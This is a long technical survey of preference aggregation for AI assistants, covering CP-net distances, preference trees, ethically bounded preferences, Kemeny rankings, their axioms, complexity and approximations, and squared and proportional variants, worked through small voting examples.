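Loreggia and colleagues tested the approximations on 1,000 random CP-nets of each size from two to nine features. At nine features, computing the exact distance between two CP-nets took about 33 seconds, while either approximation took 27 milliseconds.

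They also took CP-nets in threes and checked which of two was closer to the third. O-CPD gave a different answer from the exact distance in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%, and both rates stayed fairly stable as the number of features grew. Two simpler measures, which treated the tables as lists of numbers, did worse. The average error in the distance was at most about 10%, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average. In the table above, O-CPD is 52% too high for the warning and 62% too low for the length, yet its average error over the three single-feature disagreements is only 11%. The share of wrong comparisons is therefore the better guide for finding a user's nearest neighbour.

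Loreggia and colleagues used random CP-nets because they had no real ones, and the error rates for people are hard to know. Real users of an assistant agree about a lot, so many of them will be at similar distances from one another, and a small error can then reverse a comparison. A uniform random draw also favours CP-nets with many conditions, because there are far more of them, while people's preferences are probably simpler. For users with no conditional preferences, I-CPD never puts the farther of two people closer, because both I-CPD and the exact distance depend only on how many features the users disagree about. O-CPD can still get the comparison wrong, as it does for Ana, so the ranking of the two methods in the experiment might not hold for real users.

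### A learned distance

*CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, trained a neural network to predict the exact distance between two CP-nets. Two matching encoders turned each CP-net's tables and pattern of dependencies into a short list of numbers, and further layers combined the two lists into an estimate of the distance. For each size from three to seven features, the group generated 1,000 random CP-nets, trained the network on the pairs among 900 of them and tested it on the other 100.

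CPMetric was more accurate than the earlier approximations and took less time, even when it had few training examples. There are more than $5\times10^{40}$ possible CP-nets with seven features, so it must have learned something general about them. But its training examples need exact distances, which take too long to compute as the number of features grows. Loreggia and colleagues hoped to ease this problem by training an encoder on small CP-nets and reusing it on larger ones. The design also doesn't guarantee a proper distance, since the network's answer could change when the two users are swapped, or violate the triangle inequality.

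### Preference trees

Another way to make the problem manageable is to ask users which features matter most. A lexicographic preference tree lists the features from most to least important, and the first feature on which two options differ decides between them. A feature's importance and its preferred value can both depend on the features above it. Any two different options can then be compared, and exactly one point in the tree decides each comparison.

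Li and Kazimipour use this to compute the exact Kendall tau distance without listing the options. For each point in one user's tree and each point in the other's, their algorithm uses a formula to count the pairs of options that the two points decide in opposite ways. It then adds these counts to get the distance. The running time is proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes.

In one example, two travellers choose flights to a conference. The first cares most about leaving a couple of days early, then about flying by day, then about having a stopover. The second cares most about flying at night. Among night flights, the second traveller wants first to avoid stopovers and then to leave early. Among day flights, this traveller wants first to leave just in time, and whether they prefer a stopover depends on the departure date. These three features give eight kinds of flight, and the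 travellers disagree about which is better in 20 of the 28 possible pairs.

On random trees with 20 features, the algorithm took about 15 seconds on average, while checking every pair was impractical beyond 11 features. With limits on the trees' size and the number of conditions, the algorithm handled 50 features in about 25 seconds.

The completed orders behind O-CPD are lexicographic too, so the top feature dominates in both methods, but with a tree the user has chosen that feature. Trees still make the strong assumption that no improvement in the less important features can make up for a loss in the most important one. They can't represent the preferences of someone who would accept a missing warning in exchange for a much better answer. Li and Kazimipour also note that human preferences are often incomplete and possibly inconsistent, but their algorithm needs complete trees.

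### Combining several CP-nets

An early proposal for groups keeps everyone's CP-net and holds a vote whenever the group has to compare two options. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004), in *CP nets*, give the example of a host with three guests. Alice and Carol prefer fish to beef, Bob prefers beef to fish, and all three want white wine with fish and red with beef. The host could follow the majority, rank the guests by importance, or add up how far each meal is from each guest's favourite. Rossi and colleagues tested five such rules against conditions adapted from Arrow's. Only the Pareto rule, which puts one meal above another only if nobody objects, met them all. It can do so despite Arrow's theorem because it may leave options uncompared, and it compares the fewest pairs of the five. In the example, it ranks white wine above red with fish but doesn't settle whether the host should cook fish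 or beef.

Users can also vote on one feature at a time, learning the result of each vote before the next. This always produces a result, and Loreggia and colleagues proved that O-CPD can justify the method in a precise sense. But the method needs the same shared order of features as O-CPD, and the result may be nobody's favourite. Suppose three users each want a different two of three features: a warning, a referral and a long answer. Every feature then wins by 2–1, so the assistant gives a long answer with a warning and a referral, which none of the users put first.

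A different aim is to merge the users' CP-nets into a single CP-net that disagrees with them as little as possible. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, count disagreements only on pairs of options that differ in one feature. Such pairs are easy to check, and every complete CP-net compares them all. With ten binary features, however, there are only 5,120 such pairs, about 1% of the total, so the merged CP-net may fit the users less well on choices between options that differ in several features.

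The advantage is that each feature's table can be merged separately by following the majority in every situation. However, the merged table can be much larger than the users' tables combined. If there are eleven users and twelve features, and each user's view of the twelfth feature depends on a different one of the other eleven, the users' tables for that feature have 22 rows in all, but the best merged table needs 2,048. Only the number of users causes this problem. For any fixed number of users, Ali and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best table in time proportional to the size of the input, so this is less of a concern for a small team than for a service that merges thousands of CP-nets.

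With many users, a simple shortcut is to copy the existing table that disagrees least with the others. The resulting disagreement is never more than twice the minimum. Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, proved that this limit falls to 4/3 of the minimum if each preference depends on at most one other feature. They consider such CP-nets expressive enough for many practical purposes, citing an earlier argument that most user preferences do not depend on many features.

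Three users are enough to reach that limit. Ana always wants a long answer, Ben wants one only if there is a warning, and Carla wants one only if there is a referral:

| Situation | Ana | Ben | Carla | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and referral | long | long | long | long |
| Warning only | long | long | short | long |
| Referral only | long | short | long | long |
| Neither | long | short | short | short |

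The majority column overrules each user once, for a total of three disagreements. Copying Ana's table overrules Ben and Carla twice each, for a total of four, and copying Ben's or Carla's is no better. Copying adds only one disagreement, but all four fall on the two users whose tables the program didn't copy, and a guarantee about the total doesn't prevent that.

### Measuring preferences against ethical priorities

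Rossi's group wanted a distance between CP-nets mainly to check preferences against ethical principles. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) states that the principles should override the preferences where the two conflict. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes the procedure. One CP-net represents a user's preferences and another represents the ethical priorities. If the distance between them is below a threshold, the system follows the user's preferences. If it is above, the system goes through the user's options in order of preference until it reaches one that is within a second threshold of what the priorities recommend.

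This is more flexible than a fixed list of banned options, because a user whose preferences are mostly acceptable keeps full control. But the outcome depends heavily on the distance measure. Suppose the priorities favour warnings and a user wants none, while the two agree on referrals and length. With O-CPD and a threshold of 0.3, the system steps in if the warning is the first feature (a distance of 0.57). If the warning is the last feature (0.14), the system does nothing and leaves out the warning every time. If a missing warning can injure someone, agreement about length does not make up for it, and a rule that requires the warning would be safer than a limit on the overall distance.

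In the 2017 slides, Rossi had also asked where morality should enter a collective decision. The system could check each member's preferences before the vote or check the group's result afterwards. Suppose the priorities favour a warning, a referral and a long answer, and three users each want just one of these, a different one in each case. Each user departs from the priorities on two of the three features, an I-CPD distance of 0.67, which is within a threshold of 0.7. But the users reject every feature by 2–1, so the group's answer goes against the priorities on all three. If instead each user rejects just one feature, a different one in each case, the group's answer follows the priorities exactly, although a strict threshold would have overridden every member before the vote. Checking the result makes more sense when the aim is to prevent harm, because the harm comes from the group's answer.

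*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* also describes an experiment in which following the principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions from the user's point of view. How reassuring this is depends on the thresholds and on how often preferences and principles conflict, because a loose threshold rarely changes the decision and so rarely makes it worse for the user.

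Someone has to choose those thresholds and the priorities. Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide on the principles, and note that these differ between cultures and change over time. They want affected communities, consumer groups and policymakers to take part, but don't propose a way of reaching a decision. The law sets some of a hiring committee's priorities, and the committee should not be able to loosen them. For a shared assistant, the provider would probably set the thresholds by default, and users may not realise that a threshold determines when the system overrides them.

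The designer who sets the threshold will also need data on real users, which the experiments with random CP-nets cannot supply. A threshold of 0.3 might flag one user in a hundred or nearly everyone, depending on how far real people's preferences are from the chosen principles. The designer would have to collect CP-nets from actual users, check that they predict the users' choices, and examine cases above and below the threshold.

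## Finding the ranking closest to all users' rankings

A designer can combine a group's preference orders by finding the ranking with the smallest total distance from all of them. When the distance is Kendall tau, this is called a Kemeny ranking. Kemeny proposed the idea in 1959, along with his axioms for the distance. The method suits short lists of options that every user can rank, like the three kinds of health answer.

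For the eleven users, the totals are:

| Ranking | Reversed pairs for each of the six | Reversed pairs for each of the five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| B≻A≻C | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| B≻C≻A | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| A≻C≻B | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| C≻A≻B | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| C≻B≻A | 3 | 1 | 23 |

The Kemeny ranking is A≻B≻C, the same as the majority order.

The pairwise votes are enough to work this out. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, splits the total into two parts. On each pair of options, any ranking reverses at least the minority's votes, which here add up to 5 + 5 + 0 = 10 reversals. Each time a ranking overrules a majority, the total rises by that majority's margin. B≻A≻C overrules the 6–5 vote for A over B, so its total is 10 + 1 = 11. The Kemeny ranking is therefore the one that overrules the smallest total margin. If the majority preferences contain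 no cycle, it overrules no majority.

The rule also gives a ranking when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose the two people with the order C≻A≻B join the group, so that A beats B by 8–5, B beats C by 11–2 and C beats A by 7–6. Every ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. Contradicting the majority for C over A adds 1 disagreement to the total, compared with 3 for A over B and 9 for B over C. The Kemeny ranking is therefore still A≻B≻C, now with a total of 14 disagreements. With three options, the rule always resolves a cycle by overruling the narrowest majority.

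Sometimes no single majority is the narrowest. In the group of three users with the orders A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B, every margin is 1, and all three users' orders tie with a total of 4. A designer then needs another way to choose among them, such as a random draw.

### The conditions that single out Kemeny's rule

Many rules agree with the majority when there is no cycle, so a designer needs a reason to prefer this one. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that it is the only rule for producing rankings that meets three conditions:

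- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Consistency: if two separate groups arrive at the same ranking, the merged group arrives at it too. If each group has several tied rankings, the merged group's rankings are exactly the ones they share.
- The Condorcet condition: if a majority prefers x to y, the result never puts y immediately above x. If the users are evenly split, swapping two neighbouring options makes the result no better or worse.

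Kemeny's rule meets the last two conditions. Merging two groups adds their total distances, so a ranking that minimises both totals also minimises the sum. And if a ranking places y immediately above x but a majority prefers x, swapping them changes no other pair and lowers the total. For the same reason, a Condorcet winner always comes first, since otherwise swapping it with the option just above it would lower the total. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other rule meets all three conditions.

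Borda's rule is consistent but does not always put the Condorcet winner first, as the eleven users' preferences show. Kemeny's rule has both properties, but it is consistent only for whole rankings. Young and Levenglick also proved that no rule for choosing a winner can be consistent and always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Under Kemeny's rule, two groups can therefore have the same top option, yet a different option can come first when their preferences are combined.

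Suppose a second team has sixteen members, six with the order A≻C≻B, five with C≻B≻A and five with B≻A≻C. Its Kemeny ranking is A≻C≻B, so the direct answer (A) comes first, as it does for the team of thirteen. In the merged group of 29, however, B beats A by 15–14 and C by 16–13, so the answer with warnings (B) comes first. Combining preferences region by region may therefore give a provider a different policy from pooling all the users, even if every region has the same favourite.

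Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives a second set of conditions that only Kemeny's rule meets. The rule must treat all users alike and all options alike, follow unanimous preferences, be consistent in the sense above, and satisfy local independence, a weaker version of Arrow's independence condition. Local independence requires options that are next to one another in the final ranking to keep their order when the options above and below them are removed. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) gives a similar result that involves only removals from the top and bottom of the ranking.

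This condition protects the group from some kinds of manipulation. Young describes 100 voters who rank three serious proposals and three weak ones that political strategists have added. Borda's rule puts the serious proposals in the order c, a, b. Without the weak proposals, it reverses the order to b, a, c. Kemeny's rule ranks the serious proposals a, b, c in both cases.

### The conditions it fails

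Kemeny's rule always produces a ranking, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must fail independence. For example, the group of thirteen prefers C to A by 7–6, but the Kemeny ranking puts A above C. If the six with the order A≻B≻C move B to last place, C beats both other options and moves above A into first place, although nobody has changed how they compare A and C.

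Local independence does not help here because B stands between A and C. It also does not stop a designer from changing the result by splitting an option. Suppose the designer replaces "refer the person to a doctor" with four kinds of referral, and everyone ranks the four next to one another and in the same order. A ranking that keeps A first now has to overrule four 7–6 votes, whose margins add up to 4. A ranking that puts B first and A last overrules only the 8–5 vote for A over B, which has a margin of 3. Splitting the referral option therefore switches the assistant from direct answers to answers with warnings.

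Users can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose four of nine users have the order A≻B≻C, two have B≻A≻C and three have C≻B≻A. If everyone reports honestly, B beats both other options and comes first. If the four report A≻C≻B instead, they create a cycle whose narrowest majority is the 5–4 vote for B over A. The closest ranking then goes against that majority and puts A, the four users' favourite, first.

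*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) measures a user's gain from lying by the number of pairs of options on which the combined ranking agrees with the user's true ranking. With m options, lying can in some cases multiply this number by at least $m(m-1)/2 - m$, or 35 for ten options. These are worst cases, and to exploit them a user would have to know a lot about everyone else's preferences, which is plausible in a committee of nine but much less so among thousands of annotators.

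### Computing the ranking exactly

Checking every ranking is easy for three options, which have six possible orders, but twenty options have about 2.4 quintillion. Finding the closest ranking is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is hard even for three users. It is easy for two, because either user's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is hard for four users and asked whether it is also hard for three. In July 2026 the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof that it is, after about four hours of work that built on its earlier proof for five users. Peters simplified the proof with the help of AI models and had it checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. He also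 proved that it is hard to check whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking, so users can't easily verify that a provider has found one.

Agreement among users makes the problem easy. If more than two-thirds of them agree on every pair of options, the majority order is the only Kemeny ranking, as Madarasi notes. Majorities this large cannot form a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Each user's order can match at most two of those three preferences, so the three majorities cannot all exceed two-thirds. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists other easy cases, including single-peaked preferences like those of the eleven users.

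For other groups, the number of options matters most. A program can try all 720 rankings of six options. For somewhat longer lists, it can build the answer up from smaller sets, because the best ranking that starts with a given option continues with the best ranking of the rest. It solves the problem once for each set of options, or about a million times for twenty options.

Another exact method writes the problem as an integer program. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the result puts option i above option j and 0 otherwise, and let $w_{ij}$ be the number of users who prefer i to j. The program maximises

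$$\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

subject to $x_{ij}+x_{ji}=1$ for every pair and $x_{ij}+x_{jk}+x_{ki}\le 2$ for every three options. The first constraint makes the program choose an order for each pair, and the second rules out cycles. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) speeds up such searches by first proving, for some pairs, which option must come first. It does this in whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding errors of many commercial solvers.

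### Approximations

When finding the Kemeny ranking would take too long, a designer can accept a ranking that is nearly as close. One method is to find the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance, which a computer can do quickly. Because $K \le F \le 2K$, this ranking's total Kendall tau distance is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's. Its Kendall tau total is no more than its footrule total, which is no more than the Kemeny ranking's footrule total, and that is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's Kendall tau total.

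A factor of two is a weak guarantee. With the eleven users, it allows any total up to 20, which covers the first three rankings in the table, including one that puts A first and another that puts A last. The methods also differ in their other properties. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) finds that, among several well-known approximations, only Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win, always puts a Condorcet winner first.

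Soft Condorcet Optimization, the fast method of Lanctot and colleagues for ranking AI agents, turns the search into a form that suits machine learning. Each option a has a rating $\theta_a$, and sorting the ratings gives the ranking. An exact count of reversals would add 1 whenever a user prefers a to b but b has the higher rating. That count jumps suddenly as the ratings cross, which leaves an algorithm no slope to follow. The method therefore replaces it with a smooth penalty,

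$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}$$

The penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is much higher than b's and close to 1 if it is much lower. A smaller τ makes the change between 0 and 1 sharper. The algorithm starts with equal ratings and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the total penalty, using a few votes at a time. It can therefore update the ranking as new votes arrive, and can use votes that cover only some of the options.

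Lanctot and colleagues compare Soft Condorcet Optimization with Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose two voters have the order A≻B≻C and three have C≻A≻B. C is the Condorcet winner, but Elo puts A first because A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C wins only 6. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the ratings with the lowest total penalty always put the Condorcet winner first if there is one. However, the algorithm may not find those ratings, because it can get stuck at others where every small change increases the penalty.

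In their tests, the method rarely got stuck on short lists. The tests covered 12,680 sets of votes. In every group of lists with up to 500 options, the method put the Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of the cases that had one. For longer lists, the share fell to 56%. The reported distances from the exact Kemeny ranking are small, but they come from lists of at most ten options, where an exact method would also have worked. The evidence for longer lists is less direct. They ranked 52,958 players of the board game Diplomacy and used the ranking to predict the finishing order of seven-player games. It got an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players wrong, compared with 8.34 for Elo, which is a small gain.

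The same penalty can train a reward model. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes it as a replacement for the usual Bradley–Terry formula, so that developers can choose the voting rule instead of getting one by default. In theory, training then searches for the Kemeny ranking, but only among rankings that the reward model can represent. If the model can only give the same score to two answers that users see differently, no penalty will put them in the right order.

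### Other rules as the nearest agreement

The Kemeny ranking can also be described in terms of swaps. If the users' orders are changed by swapping neighbouring options until they all match, the Kemeny ranking is the shared order that takes the fewest swaps in total. Many other voting rules fit this pattern, which researchers call distance rationalisation. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) explains that such a rule needs a set of profiles on which the users count as agreeing and a distance from the actual profile to each of them. The rule picks the winner of the nearest profile in the set.

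Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule of this kind in 1876. Under his rule, users count as agreeing if there is a Condorcet winner, and the distance is the number of swaps needed to produce one. In the group of thirteen, A beats B and loses to C by one vote. If one of the five users who rank B≻C≻A swaps C and A, then A beats C by 7–6 and is the Condorcet winner. B would need two swaps and C five, so A wins.

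The choice of ingredients can decide the result. For the original eleven users, four rules give:

| Rule | Users agree when | What the distance counts | Nearest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | everyone has the same order | swaps | A≻B≻C, 10 swaps |
| Dodgson | there is a Condorcet winner | swaps | A, no swaps |
| Plurality (most first places wins) | everyone has the same favourite | users who change their order | A, 5 users |
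| Borda | everyone has the same favourite | swaps | B, 6 swaps |

The description of plurality comes from *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), and *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (2016) shows that Borda's rule and similar scoring rules also fit the pattern. Kemeny's and Borda's rules both count swaps here but pick different winners. Borda's rule picks B because getting all eleven users to put B first takes one swap from each of the six, or six in total, while getting them to put A first takes two from each of the five, or ten in total.

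Saying that a rule picks the "nearest agreement" is a weak argument for it, because almost any rule can be described this way. For example, a rule that always follows the oldest user fits the description if the distance between two different profiles is 1 when everyone in one profile ranks the other's winner first, and 2 otherwise. This is a proper distance, since no route through a third profile can be shorter than 2. The nearest profile with a unanimous favourite is then always one that agrees with the oldest user. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) therefore suggests judging such a justification by how natural the distance is.

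The distance in that example is artificial because it was built from the answer it was supposed to justify. Counting swaps is more natural, and Kemeny's axioms support it, but they don't settle what counts as agreement. If an assistant only has to choose one kind of answer, agreement on a favourite seems to be enough, which favours Borda's rule. If it needs a full ranking in case a policy forbids the first choice, the whole order matters.

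### When there is a correct ranking

A better justification has to explain why the closest ranking is worth having. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Young, 1995) contrasts two views of voting. Arrow and most later writers treat it as a way to combine different values, whereas Condorcet used it to combine information. He assumed that people who disagree are making different mistakes about the same question.

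Condorcet's view makes Kemeny's rule a method of statistical estimation. It needs three premises:

- One ranking of the options is correct.
- On every pair, each user judges correctly with the same probability p, which is more than one half.
- Users make their mistakes independently, both of one another and from one pair to the next.

Young illustrates the method with votes from Condorcet's work, but chooses the subject himself. Sixty people compare three ways to reduce crime: more police (a), longer sentences (b) and training for former prisoners (c). They prefer a to b by 33–27, b to c by 42–18 and c to a by 35–25. If a≻b≻c is correct, 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of the 180 judgements are right and 80 are wrong, so the probability of these votes is proportional to $p^{100}(1-p)^{80}$. If b≻c≻a is correct, 104 judgements are right, the most for any ranking. With p = 0.6, the votes are about five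 times as likely under b≻c≻a as under a≻b≻c.

For any p above one half, the ranking that makes the votes most likely is the one that agrees with the most judgements, which is the Kemeny ranking. If p is below one half, the ranking that makes the votes most likely is the one farthest from the users' orders.

The independence premise has an awkward consequence. Someone whose mistakes on different pairs were independent would sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no preference order allows. A noise model that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957 avoids this by giving probabilities to whole orders. If the correct ranking is σ, the probability that a user reports the order π is proportional to

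$$\phi^{K(\pi,\sigma)}$$

where K is the Kendall tau distance and φ is between 0 and 1. Each further reversed pair multiplies the probability by φ. With φ = 0.5 and three options, 38% of users report the correct ranking, 19% report each order one swap away, and 5% report its exact reverse. If users report independently, the Kemeny ranking is again the most likely truth, as *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) notes.

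The most likely ranking does not always start with the option that is most likely to be best. Suppose the eleven users are judging which health answer leads to the best outcomes, that each is right 60% of the time on any pair, and that all six rankings were equally probable before anyone voted. The Kemeny ranking, A≻B≻C, is then the most likely at 47%, followed by B≻A≻C at 31% and B≻C≻A at 21%. Because the second and third rankings both put B first, B has a 52% chance of being the best answer, compared with 47% for A. If users are right 70% of the time, A is more likely to be best, at 62%. An assistant that needs only the best answer should add up the probabilities of the rankings that put each answer first, instead of taking the top of the Kemeny ranking.

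Each premise can also fail on factual questions. When most people share a misconception, asking more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain. Users who have read the same article share its mistakes, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one. If some users are more accurate than others, finding the most likely ranking requires giving more weight to the more accurate users' judgements. The premises fit best when people share a goal and know something about how to reach it. Young's examples include central bankers who all want long-term growth but disagree about interest rates. Annotators who separately check which of several answers has the fewest factual errors are in a similar position.

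### When users want different things

Kemeny treated the rankings as data and looked for the one ranking that best represents them, which doesn't require there to be a correct ranking. This approach assumes that the number of reversed pairs measures what each user loses, and that every reversal counts equally, regardless of the user or the options involved. It also assumes that the group cares only about the total loss, not how it is shared.

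These are judgements about fairness, and they can change which ranking is chosen for the eleven users. A≻B≻C has ten reversals, all with the rankings of the five users, while B≻A≻C has eleven, one for each user. A rule that minimises the sum of squared distances, such as the one in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024), or one that minimises the largest distance, would choose B≻A≻C instead.

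More generally, if over half the users share the same order, that order is the Kemeny ranking, whatever the others prefer. This makes sense if the users are estimating a fact, because the larger group supplies more evidence. If they want different things, it is a poor compromise, because the majority gets its entire order. The ranking is more of a compromise when different users make up the majority on each pair, as in the group of thirteen, because no single group decides the whole ranking.

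Young counts it in the rule's favour that searching for truth and searching for compromise lead to the same method. This is convenient for calculation, but a justification for one purpose doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. If the eleven are estimating a fact, the five have reason to think again when they learn that they are in the minority, but they have no such reason if they simply dislike taking medical risks. Adding more users can bring a factual estimate closer to the truth, but in a conflict of values it only gives a more precise measure of each camp's size.

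The orders give some evidence about which reading fits. If users were making random mistakes around A≻B≻C, then under Mallows' model more people should have B≻A≻C, which is one swap away, than B≻C≻A, which is two swaps away. In the example, five people have B≻C≻A and nobody has B≻A≻C. Eleven people are too few to settle much, but the same pattern among thousands would be strong evidence of separate camps. It still wouldn't prove that the camps have different values, because they might just have read different sources. Where camps exist, a summary with more than one ranking may be better, and *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) develops one.

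Many questions for an assistant involve disagreements about both facts and values. For example, how often people come to harm after a direct answer without warnings is a factual question, so a designer should look for data on it before counting opinions. But voting can't reveal the correct amount of risk to accept in exchange for a plainer answer, because that depends on values. Annotators who only mark one answer as "better" combine their judgments on both questions. A designer could instead ask them separately which answer is more accurate and which they would rather receive, then treat the first set of replies as evidence and the second as competing claims.

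## Minimising total disagreement or the largest disagreement

The Kemeny ranking of the eleven users matches six of them exactly, so all the disagreement is with the other five. A designer who cares about this can keep the same distances and combine them differently. One option is to square each user's distance before adding, so that one user at distance 2 counts as much as four users at distance 1. Another is to minimise only the largest distance from any user.

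| Ranking | Distance from each of the six | Distance from each of the five | Sum | Sum of squares | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| B≻A≻C | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| B≻C≻A | 2 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 2 |

A≻B≻C has the smallest sum, while B≻A≻C has the smallest sum of squares and the smallest maximum. The other three rankings, which all put C above B, do worse than B≻A≻C on every criterion.

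Some algebra shows why the criteria differ. Suppose a share α of the users has one order, the rest have another, and the two orders disagree on d pairs. A ranking on a shortest path between them disagrees with the first order on k pairs and with the second on d − k.

- The average distance is $\alpha k+(1-\alpha)(d-k)$. It rises or falls steadily as k grows, so the best k is at one end, and the larger group gets its whole order.
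- The average squared distance is $\alpha k^2+(1-\alpha)(d-k)^2$, which is smallest at $k=(1-\alpha)d$. The larger a group is, the closer the result is to its order.
- The largest distance is smallest at $k=d/2$, whatever the sizes of the groups.

If the groups had eight and three members instead of six and five, minimising the sum of squared distances would still select B≻A≻C, with a total of 11 against 12 for A≻B≻C. With nine and two members, it would select A≻B≻C. Minimising the largest distance would select B≻A≻C even if a million users wanted A≻B≻C and only one wanted B≻C≻A.

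B≻A≻C is an even split only when measured by Kendall tau distance. If the assistant always gives the top-ranked answer, the five users get their favourite every time and the six never get theirs.

### The squared Kemeny rule

In 1959, Kemeny proposed minimising either the sum of the disagreements or the sum of their squares, and called the results the median and the mean. Young and Levenglick preferred the median because the mean does not always follow majorities. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, by Patrick Lederer, Dominik Peters and Tomasz Wąs, revives the mean for cases where following the majority is undesirable. If someone sorts hotels 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location, the median (the Kemeny ranking) is the same as the price ranking, so reviews and location have no effect.

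When the squared rule combines two rankings, it sides with each on the pairs where they disagree in proportion to its weight. In one example, the price and review rankings of six hotels in New Haven disagree on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the combined ranking agrees with the price ranking on seven of those pairs and with the review ranking on the other three. Lederer, Peters and Wąs prove that the squared rule is the only one that satisfies this proportionality property together with neutrality, consistency and a mild continuity condition. Their theorem closely parallels Young and Levenglick's, with proportionality in place of the Condorcet condition.

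With more than two orders, the guarantee is much weaker. If a share α of the users has the same order, the result reverses at most a fraction $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ of the pairs in that order. That is 50% of the pairs for a group of 80% of the users, and 82% for a group of 60%. For a group of half the users or fewer, the bound is 100% or more, so it guarantees nothing. If the members of a group have different orders, a separate bound limits their average distance from the result to at most about $\sqrt{1/(4\alpha)}$ of all pairs, or 71% for a group of half the users.

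Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, shows how badly the rule can treat a small group. Number five options from 1 to 5, and suppose that the users have these orders:

| Share of users | Order |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 30% | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| 30% | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 |
| 30% | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 |

The squared Kemeny ranking is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the reverse of what the 10% want. Their proportional share would be one of the ten pairs of options ranked their way, and they get none. Swapping the last two options would give them one, but it would also move the result further from 60% of the users and raise the average squared distance from 20.2 to 20.4.

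Lederer's alternative, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, gives each group a budget in proportion to its size. For the eleven users, the total budget is 3, one unit for each pair of options, so the six start with 1.64 and the five with 1.36. The rule first picks the option with the highest Borda score, weighting users by their budgets. Here that is B, and placing it first uses 2 units. The groups split this in proportion to how much each contributed to B's score, so 0.75 comes from the six and 1.25 from the five. The six then have 0.89 left and the five have 0.11, so the six's preference for A over C decides the remaining order, and the result is B≻A≻C.

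This rule guarantees that any group whose members all have the same order agrees with the result on at least its share of all pairs, rounded down. A more complicated version extends the guarantee to groups whose members have different orders. But the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because pairs on which everyone agrees count towards a group's share. The five are entitled to 5/11 of three pairs, which rounds down to one, and A≻B≻C already gives them one by putting B above C, as everyone wanted. A designer who wants the five to have some influence should count only the pairs on which people disagree.

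Users can also manipulate the squared rule. If five of the six users report A≻C≻B instead of their true preference, A≻B≻C, they look more extreme, and the squared Kemeny ranking changes from B≻A≻C to A≻B≻C. Computing the ranking is NP-hard even for four orders, although an exact solver handled up to 80 options in reasonable time. The ordinary Kemeny ranking's sum of squares is always at most twice the minimum, but it is a poor substitute because the two rankings can agree on only one pair of options.

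### Averaging scoring rules

An AI system often has to keep ranking new options, so a group may need to agree on a scoring rule instead of a single ranking. Each user's rule gives a weight to every feature of an answer, such as accuracy or caution, and an answer's score is the weighted sum of its features. The usual way to combine such rules is to average the weights. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can leave a minority with no influence on the ranking. If 60% of users want more caution and 40% want less, to the same degree, the average is a weaker preference for more caution, which ranks every set of answers exactly as the majority would.

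They propose averaging the directions of the weights instead. Their angular mean minimises the sum of squared angles between the group's rule and the users' rules. In this example the two groups are 180° apart, and the best compromise is 72° from the majority and 108° from the minority. If the answers are spread evenly in all directions, the share of pairs on which two rules disagree is the angle between them divided by 180°. The compromise therefore agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, on such data, the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share in the long run. When each batch of options is large, the squared Kemeny rule behaves the same way.

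The example also shows that proportional agreement can have a drawback. A direction 72° from "more caution" has a weight of only 0.31 on caution and 0.95 on features that neither group cares about. The rule therefore ranks answers mostly by these irrelevant features, and each group gets its share of agreements largely by chance. Groups with exactly opposite preferences are an extreme case, but counting agreements is not enough to detect this problem.

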